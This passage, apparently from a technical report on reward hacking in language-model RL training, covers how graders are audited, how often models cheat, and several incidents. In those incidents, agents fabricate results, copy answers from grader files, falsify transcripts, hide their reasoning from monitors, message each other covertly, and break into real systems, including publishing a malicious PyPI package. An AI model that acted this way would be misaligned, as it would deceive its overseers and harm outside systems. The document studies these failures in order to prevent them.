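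To check repairs like this one, they gave the new instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept a repair only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than rerunning the reference solution, although it still tests only one person's reading of the task.

For tasks taken from public software, a pass by a strong model can't replace a blind attempt by a person. The model may remember the answer, so its success is weaker evidence that the task can be solved from its instructions. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the instructions didn't ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it knew about the parameter from the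 software's release notes.

### Grading known answers

Developers can test a grader by giving it answers whose quality they already know. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates simulated office work, tests each grader on a valid completion and on incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. An environment that fails is repaired and then goes through the whole review again.

Some of the known-bad answers should come from a crude program that doesn't attempt the task. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an environment in which a model diagnoses faulty training jobs. In an early version, information attached to the prompt gave away the answers, and a simple keyword rule scored a perfect 1.000. After the fix, the same rule scored 0.296. Reading the grader's code might not have revealed the leak, because it was in the prompt.

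A program that gives the same answer for every input can score well if that answer is correct for most of the test cases. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes RL for teams of agents in 147 environments. In one of them, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended on exactly that score.

One correction, known as Youden's $J$, scores valid and invalid cases separately:

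$$J = \text{share of valid cases accepted} + \text{share of invalid cases rejected} - 1$$

If 93% of the cases are invalid, a program that rejects everything is right 93% of the time, but its $J$ is $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$. Tossing a coin for each case also gives 0 on average, and a perfect program gets 1. $J$ is calculated the same way as a grader's gap, $1 - a - b$, but here it is applied to the model's answers.

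One of the Avalon environments multiplied the two shares instead. A constant answer earned nothing, but random guessing earned $0.5 \times 0.5$, a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, guessing scored about eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. Testing only constant answers would have missed this fault, so random answers belong in the test set too.

Known-bad answers can also be subtle. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, damaged the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in 780 ways, for instance by rescaling values, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations the task asked for were missing. Models told to attack the same tasks had found none of these five faults.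 The models were looking for shortcuts, whereas the damaged outputs tested how much error a grader would accept.

### Having a model look for exploits

A capable model can try many more shortcuts than a developer can list. Xiaomi's developers gave a "hack agent" examples of exploits from earlier experiments and told it to check for those and look for new ones. It found many that had never appeared in training. The developers kept closing the exploits it found and rerunning it until it could no longer exploit any of the environments. Reviews during training still confirmed some hacking, but it stayed below 2% of attempts, and the developers gave those attempts zero reward.

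How many exploitable tasks a search finds depends heavily on the model used. Rajan asked two Claude models for patches that would pass the tests on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the bug. He ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution and called a task hackable if the two behaved differently on some input. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for an average of 57.8% over three runs, or 32.0% when it couldn't see part of the reference solution.

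These rates overstate how common serious faults are, because a different result on an obscure input may be harmless. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks showed a difference on an input that the bug report described. The sample also came from just two of the benchmark's twelve software projects. But both models were tested on the same tasks, so the comparison shows how much an audit by an older model can miss.

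Some apparent exploits are correct solutions. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" matched that solution. A developer who counted every pass as a successful attack would have tried to fix graders that were working properly.

The wording of the developer's request also affects whether a model finds exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers trained models on examples of half of the kinds and tested them on the rest. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. If a model that wasn't asked to cheat finds no exploits, the result may therefore reflect the model's tendencies more than the soundness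 of the environment.

Blocking one way to cheat can lead a model to use another. After Avalon's developers removed later fixes from the histories of a set of coding projects, the model downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The developers advise enforcing the general property, in this case that the model cannot reach the solution, instead of blocking each route as it appears.

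The developers had audited their environments before training began, but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. In 60 environments, the model could see part of the reference answer, the grading criteria or the names of hidden tests in feedback, error messages or similar text. Many of the other fixes were for crashes and broken tasks rather than exploits. The developers say they first noticed many kinds of fault in the model's attempts, not by reading the code.

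### How little a clean sample proves

Suppose that experts read $n$ randomly chosen attempts and find no exploit. If the true rate of exploits is $p$, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.

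| Clean attempts | Highest plausible exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

So 300 clean attempts, which could take experts weeks to read, rule out only rates above about 1%. Cheating started at that rate in the earlier worked example, and training eventually made it dominant. RL also produces far more attempts than anyone can read. Each step of Xiaomi's training run used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts. At an exploit rate of 0.1%, each step would contain about 25 successful exploits for training to reinforce, and even 3,000 clean attempts couldn't rule out that rate.

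The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every exploit they read. If they recognise only half, 300 clean attempts count as only 150, and the limit rises to 2%. The limit also applies to the average across everything the experts sampled. If they read one attempt from each of 300 environments, an environment where the model cheats in half of its attempts has a 50% chance of looking clean. Finally, the limit applies to the model that made the attempts, and training will change that model.

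Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 10% of rewards are wrong, a sample of 30 attempts will include at least one error about 96% of the time. A small expert review is therefore worth doing early, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that there are no exploits.

### Fault rates in carefully built test sets

The best-known audits cover benchmarks, which are used for evaluation rather than training, so the fault rates they found can't be applied directly to training environments. But developers build many coding environments the same way, from real software changes and their tests, and few are likely to get as much expert attention as these benchmarks did.

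OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark. It kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of those 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the instructions didn't specify. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so valid solutions that used a different name failed before any test ran. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the instructions didn't mention. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

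OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It found about 82 faulty problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 were faulty.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter marked 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed broken tasks among them.

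Other counts differ partly because they measure different things. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, not counting tasks that are too easy to pass. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but for 223 of these the only task-specific change was to the grading files, such as running fewer unrelated tests. Their figure therefore includes some tasks that had not been giving wrong scores.

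Most of the faults in these audits made correct work fail. Rajan looked for the opposite error in their repaired version, SWE-bench Pro V2, after engineers had spent 404 hours on it. With one or two attempts per task, Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. The repair had focused on making the tasks fair to honest solutions, and engineers had mostly discarded tasks with weak tests instead of writing new ones.

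Rajan also examined data that developers used for training. SWE-smith kept 5,016 attempts by coding agents because their patches passed the tests, and trained a model on them. Rajan ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference solutions, and 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the bug report described. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and the rate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how many reviewing models had to agree. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third. No person checked these verdicts, so the rates are rough.

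### Errors by human graders

Comparing a grader with experts is only as reliable as the experts. Three experts approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, but many of the problems were still faulty. Some faults are very hard to see by reading a task. Dan and colleagues first had a model and a person compare the instructions with the tests, then examined failed attempts by strong coding agents. The second step exposed 39 suspicious tasks that the first had missed, because reviewers could investigate why a sensible solution had failed.

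Reviewers can also agree that a task is broken but disagree about why. In OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit, "not broken" was never the most common human verdict on a task that the agents had flagged. The two reviews therefore largely agreed that something was wrong, but their descriptions of the fault overlapped in only 74% of cases. Engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

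Agreement between reviewers also doesn't measure their accuracy. If two reviewers each make independent mistakes on 15% of yes-or-no questions, they agree $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$ of the time, or about 75%. A majority vote among three such reviewers is wrong only 6% of the time. But if all three fall for the same persuasive answer, they agree and the vote doesn't help.

Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval made their models better at convincing people that answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People accepted more of the wrong answers as a result. The models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model. If reviewers approve convincing mistakes, the reward strengthens whatever made the mistakes convincing. An expert check done before training can therefore overestimate how well the same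 experts will grade the trained model.

The later audits address this partly by changing what reviewers see and what they must record. OpenAI's engineers judged each task, along with its tests and reference solution, before seeing the automatic analysis. Dan and colleagues required reviewers to point to the exact line that supported or refuted each warning, and gave the most serious warnings a second independent review. Where possible, running the code is more reliable than any reviewer's opinion. None of these methods helps much with advice or writing, which have no hidden test to run.

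### Certification and Anthropic's freeze

A check applies only to the version of the task or grader that was checked. A new software library can break a working task, a repaired test can reject honest work, and a change to shared code can affect thousands of environments at once. Avalon's developers had to correct false alarms or hidden results in 23 environments, including cases where their own protections blocked honest solutions. Certification means recording which version passed which checks, and keeping any changed version out of training until it passes the same checks.

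Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and reward hacks and configuration errors were appearing faster than it could fix them or filter them out. That February, it had discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking. The company had been building tools to monitor what its models learned in RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to hack it noticed only late in training. These tools grew from a few classifiers into an automatic review of every environment before and during training, but people still had to decide what to do about each warning.

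The company then discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It tries to avoid this because such training may teach a model to hide its reasoning. It traced the problem to several configuration errors in the software that ran its environments. While searching for the cause, it also found other problems in code that had become disorganised over time.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the shared software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before it could be used in another training run.

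During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, and reinstated them only after repairing them. It doesn't report the number of environments, how often each fault affected a reward, or how many faults the review missed. So although faults were common, the 10% figure isn't directly comparable with the results of the benchmark audits.

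Human reviewers in the new process sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers still need to be able to dismiss warnings, because many are wrong. In the SWE-bench Pro repair, engineers rejected the warnings on 45 of the 200 tasks that the audits had flagged. A reviewer with a long queue who has just seen several false warnings may be too quick to reject the next one. Requiring specific evidence for a dismissal, as Dan and colleagues did, makes it harder to reject a warning hastily.

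Anthropic suspects that this work prevented more serious incidents and that gaps in it contributed to some that occurred. As partial support, it cites Hacker Opus, a model it trained on 80 of its own hackable environments. That experiment shows that concentrated exposure to such environments is harmful, but it doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented. Anthropic is also assessing its own process here.

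Outsourcing probably makes these problems worse, but this is an opinion, since none of these audits compares environments by who built them. A contractor paid per environment has more reason to deliver many of them quickly than to spend days trying to break each one. The buyer sees that the reference solution passes, which is the easiest check to satisfy. If the buyer then uses a model to review the work, it can miss the same errors as the model that wrote the tests if they share blind spots. A reviewing model that was itself trained on faulty rewards might also approve work because it looks finished.

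Rajan's results directly support one part of this argument, that models make unreliable checkers. He had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) wrongly rejected the reference solution. A second model judged whether the tests blocked the exploits, and when he ran the tests, he found that it was wrong in 30 of 61 cases. In one run it reported that seven of eight hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

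## Finding reward errors during and after training

Some faulty graders pass every check before training, and the error appears only in what the model learns to do. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases were discovered after the fact, in frontier systems where controlled experiments are impractical.

### Why an error can look like success

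An exploit raises the average reward, the obvious metric to watch during RL, just as a real skill does. In the earlier example of a cheat that the grader always rewards, the average reward kept rising even after honest success had begun to fall.

Rare exploits hardly change the average reward, and a sample of a few hundred transcripts will often contain none. Checking for known exploits doesn't find new ones. Some errors reward something that people like in small amounts, such as a caveat or a playful metaphor, so no single answer looks wrong. Tests of the finished model can also miss the problem if they never mention scoring, as happened with Anthropic's Hacker Opus.

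### What developers can watch

A second grader that plays no part in the reward gives the most direct warning of a reward error. If the training reward rises while the second score stays level, the model is probably learning something specific to the first grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. The automatic check confirmed only that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the check's code, made up plausible numbers, submitted an empty model file and passed. A hidden grader detected the fabrication by recomputing the results on other data.

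In another of these tasks, OpenAI's o3 had to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. It found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. The answers were correct, so recomputing them would not have exposed the shortcut, which showed only in the record of opened files. Developers therefore need logs of the model's actions as well as a second grader. They also have to keep the second grader out of training decisions as far as they can, because if they repeatedly pick the checkpoint it scores highest, they start selecting for its errors too.

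Starting with suspicious results is a faster way to find cheating than reading transcripts at random. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says its staff first read o3's unusually high-scoring runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They found cheating in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found far more cases.

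Reading the highest-scoring transcripts first makes cheating easier to find. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts, all of which score in the top 5%. Thirty random transcripts have a 26% chance of including a cheat ($1 - 0.99^{30}$). In the top 5%, one attempt in five is a cheat, so thirty transcripts from that group have a 99.9% chance of including one ($1 - 0.8^{30}$). But much of the cheating METR found had not produced a remarkable score, so reading high-scoring transcripts is better for discovering an exploit than for counting how often it happens. Pass-or-fail rewards have no top 5%, so developers can instead read the attempts on which two graders disagree.

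Even a very large search can miss incidents in records it leaves out. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The search had left out some runs that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for a Claude model to read. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

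The records can also be false. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, agents worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they had run. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A log that the agent can't write to is therefore better evidence than the agent's own transcript.

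The chain of thought often reveals an exploit. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, usually one that presented the shortcut as a reasonable solution. A monitor that relies on such statements would miss the other 28%, and it may accept the rationale in some of the 72%. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious of its incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor flagged nothing unless it could read the model's remarks about the harm it had caused. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents. Rogero (2026) warns in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide its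 reasoning while it continues to cheat.

Developers can also set tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, for instance by making the tests contradict the instructions. Any pass then shows cheating, so nobody has to judge whether it was honest. These tasks work only if passing earns no reward, since a reward would teach the cheating they are meant to detect. Anthropic has added a security exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It had never tried one before the incidents, and its earlier tests gave no warning of them.

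The last thing to watch for is odd habits, even if they look too trivial to investigate, because such habits revealed the next three errors.

### Three errors and how developers found them

In February 2026, partway through RL, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers and caveats, which scored well on a reward meant to encourage honesty.

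The honesty reward is the clearer fault. Anthropic wanted the model to admit real doubts, but the grader evidently gave credit for text that only resembled such admissions. An answer full of caveats looks cautious rather than dishonest, which probably helped to hide the error. The notes were easier to recognise as a symptom because they addressed a reviewer who wasn't there, a habit the model had carried over from tasks that had one. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training, and changed the environments before continuing.

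OpenAI took months to trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers and asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

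With GPT-5.4 the habit grew, and the company looked at who was getting the goblins. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared attempts at the same training task:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{mean reward with the word} - \text{mean reward without it}$$

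The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out in the audit because it scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. The comparison can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of whatever else made those answers nerdier. Deleting a creature word such as "goblin" from an answer and scoring it again would isolate the word's effect.

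Several things had hidden the error. One mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless and may even be charming, and scores on OpenAI's standard evaluations had not fallen. The faulty reward also applied only to the Nerdy personality, while goblins appeared in answers without it too. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from answers with the instructions to answers without them. Something else could also have caused both rises, but OpenAI has a plausible explanation of how the habit spread. It had reused answers from RL as examples for later supervised training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins.

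The error also outlasted the reward because OpenAI reused model outputs. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it showed another increase even though it never had that personality. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI's remedy was an instruction not to mention such creatures, which is how the public first learned of the problem. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, Wired reported on the instruction before the company explained it.

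The third error reached users on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubtful plans and encouraged their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and the new reward weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

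Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The trial had the same weakness as the reward, because both measured whether users were pleased. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the launch measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to set against the favourable results. Its launch process gave those impressions too little weight, and it released the update. Users noticed the problem within days, and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

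### How often models cheat

Published rates range from zero to more than 80%. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks with both an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model can finish only by going out of bounds. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, had a model inspect 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI, cites Cursor's review.

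The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting.

| Source | What counts as cheating | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Taking a shortcut although an honest solution exists | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
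| Anthropic, security exercise | A severely harmful act, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system | 12% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 82% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| Anthropic, coding and data tasks | Trying to get out of the test environment | 0% (Claude Mythos 5.1) | 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Cursor, cited by Rogero | Looking up a known fix, as a share of successes | 63% (Claude Opus 4.8, the only model in this review) | |
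| Gray Swan, reported by iAfrica | Scoring well through a loophole in 25 scenarios | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

These studies count different acts, so rates from different rows can't be compared. Thaman gave each model only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks, so a model with a measured rate of zero could still have a true rate of a few per cent. In Anthropic's exercises, an automated auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

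Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more, and Rogero collects their conflicting results. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which alters coding tests so that no honest solution can pass, found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* (2026), which gives agents long coding projects, found that more capable models cheat less. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same setup. To reveal the secret tests on one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

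Some of this disagreement could arise even if every study were right. Take two invented models that cheat only when they can't solve a task, and assume that cheating always works:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 30% | 70% |
| Cheats when it can't | 25% | 50% |
| Cheating as a share of all attempts | 17.5% | 15% |
| Cheating as a share of passes | 37% | 18% |

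On impossible tasks, the stronger model would cheat twice as often as the weaker one. On a set of ordinary tasks, it would cheat slightly less because it is stuck less often. Both results would be correct, but a developer who wants to know what a model does when it is stuck needs to test it on impossible tasks. Thaman's results are consistent with this. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and cheating also became more common in longer chains of tasks.

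How a company trains its models seems to affect how often they cheat as much as the models' capability does. Thaman found a cheating rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model. R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from the base model, while V3 learned mainly from examples. All of their later training differed, so RL may not account for the whole gap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also finds that RL for reasoning substantially raises the rate, and reports the highest rates for Grok 4 and the lowest for Claude models.

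Asking a model not to cheat sometimes has little effect. In METR's 2025 tests, the model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 80% when the prompt asked it not to cheat. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. Removing opportunities to cheat worked much better. In separate tests, Thaman made simple changes such as hiding the grader's files, which cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%) without reducing the number of tasks the models solved.

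The Gray Swan results don't show that new models in general cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, but Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and several recent open models also did badly. The results also come from one set of tests at one time. To estimate the trend fairly, we would need to test older models from the same companies on the same 25 scenarios.

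In Anthropic's simulations, whether newer models behaved better than older ones depended on the test. Attempts to leave the test environment became rarer with newer models, from 56% for Opus 4.6 to 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. In the security exercise, Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%) did far better than Mythos 5 (82%) but worse than the older Opus 4.6 (21%). The apparent improvement in that exercise comes mostly from comparing the new models with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly.

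Rogero describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined real coding sessions, where nobody had planted a loophole or deliberately made the tasks impossible. Transluce looked for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a severe case.

### Whether training caused Anthropic's incidents

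In August 2026, Anthropic said that faulty environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In its September assessment of the four incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The two seem to conflict, but they are easier to reconcile given what the company examined.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret data. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. One model, an internal research version, stopped when it identified its target as real.

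Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later said it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

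The company then looked for milder forms of this in its training records. A classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it:

| Model | Early in RL | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
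| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The rates stayed level or fell, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its environments do not directly encourage the behaviour. This is reasonable evidence against a strong and general incentive, but the average could stay level even if some environments reward the behaviour. Suppose biased reasoning doubles from 5% to 10% in a tenth of the environments and falls from 2% to 1.4% in the rest. The overall rate stays at about 2.3%, even though the model learns in some environments that biased reasoning earns reward. A more direct test for an incentive would compare the rewards of flagged and unflagged attempts at the same task, as OpenAI did with its goblins.

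The flagged episodes contain some evidence of weak graders. In the largest group, 42.1% of the total, the model decided that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. Whenever it was right, the violation didn't reduce its reward. Anthropic also says that biased reasoning often accompanied unintended actions, for example where nothing enforced a constraint. These records can therefore serve as a list of graders to repair.

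One group of faulty tasks more closely resembles the Mythos 5 incident. In some exercises with simulated websites and applications, flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. Models attempting them invented data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts, and wrote that this was acceptable in a simulation. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training. At that rate, a run with 25,000 attempts per step, like Xiaomi's, would have about six per step. Within the affected families of tasks, the rate in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late, but it was still higher than in most other recent models.

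In these training tasks, the model was right that the websites were simulated. Anthropic suggests that models which train mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, part of the cause may be goal misgeneralisation, as with the model that learned to choose option A, rather than a reward error. Scoring the same tasks more accurately would not have prevented that misgeneralisation.

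Another possible cause is a reward that Anthropic left out. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included some early environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Training for the second left out those environments and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing those environments a mistake.

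A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic trained another version from the same point midway through RL, using more of these environments, and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was about 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new version. This result comes from changing the training and measuring the effect, unlike the rates in the training records, which stayed level.

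Anthropic's statement about faulty environments and the assessment could both be true, because the statement is a general claim about misalignment, while the assessment concerns the source of one behaviour in a few models. Anthropic bases the general claim on its experience with several generations of models and on Hacker Opus, but doesn't quantify "disproportionately". The September assessment names reward hacking as the suspected main cause of the models' differing willingness to leave their test environment, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this.

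### What is known about the Hugging Face attack

The evidence about OpenAI's incident is much stronger on the agents' goals than on where they learned them. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a large security evaluation called ExploitGym. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another, and METR counts about 1,200 that took part. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

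Many of the agents that started the attack had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included software flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret data that would count as success. But they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they had got it, and they spent days looking for ways to deceive this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack.

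Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR's later reading of the transcripts suggests that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. This is close to the definition of reward-seeking, because the agents acted on a belief about the grader, though the belief was mistaken. The study of o3 checkpoints suggests that RL could well produce such behaviour, but the transcripts don't show which rewards, if any, produced it here.

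Rogero makes the stronger claim that training reinforced a habit among OpenAI's models of working together to find exploits. The claim is based on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. The models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages and later with administrator control, when the system crashed in early July and OpenAI found out. OpenAI removed the access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

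That is plausible, but it depends on whether attempts that used the system earned higher rewards than attempts that didn't. If they did, the updates strengthened the behaviour. If the messages made no difference to the scores, the models may have kept doing something that training neither encouraged nor stopped. METR can't settle this because its investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents, and it did not check the claims in the talk. Anthropic's simulations with Hacker Opus show that training on hackable tasks can make a model willing to carry out a similar attack, but they don't show that this happened at OpenAI.

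METR has asked AI companies to record such incidents systematically and to investigate, preferably with independent researchers, how the motives behind the worst ones arose from training and deployment. For the Hugging Face attack, investigators would need the training records from the two months before it, including the reward for each attempt. They could then compare attempts that used the exploit with attempts at the same task that did not.

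## Choosing a remedy

Developers who find a faulty reward can repair it so that further training doesn't reinforce the undesired behaviour. They can also leave it in place and limit what the model learns from it, or try to undo what the model has already learned. Some of these remedies take far more resources than others, and some hide misbehaviour without removing it.

### Repairing or removing the environment

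A repair can help a model unlearn an exploit, because attempts that use the exploit now fail while honest ones pass. But if every attempt in a group tries the old exploit, they all score zero and GRPO changes nothing. A repair therefore does more good early in training than after the model has come to use the exploit in almost every attempt.

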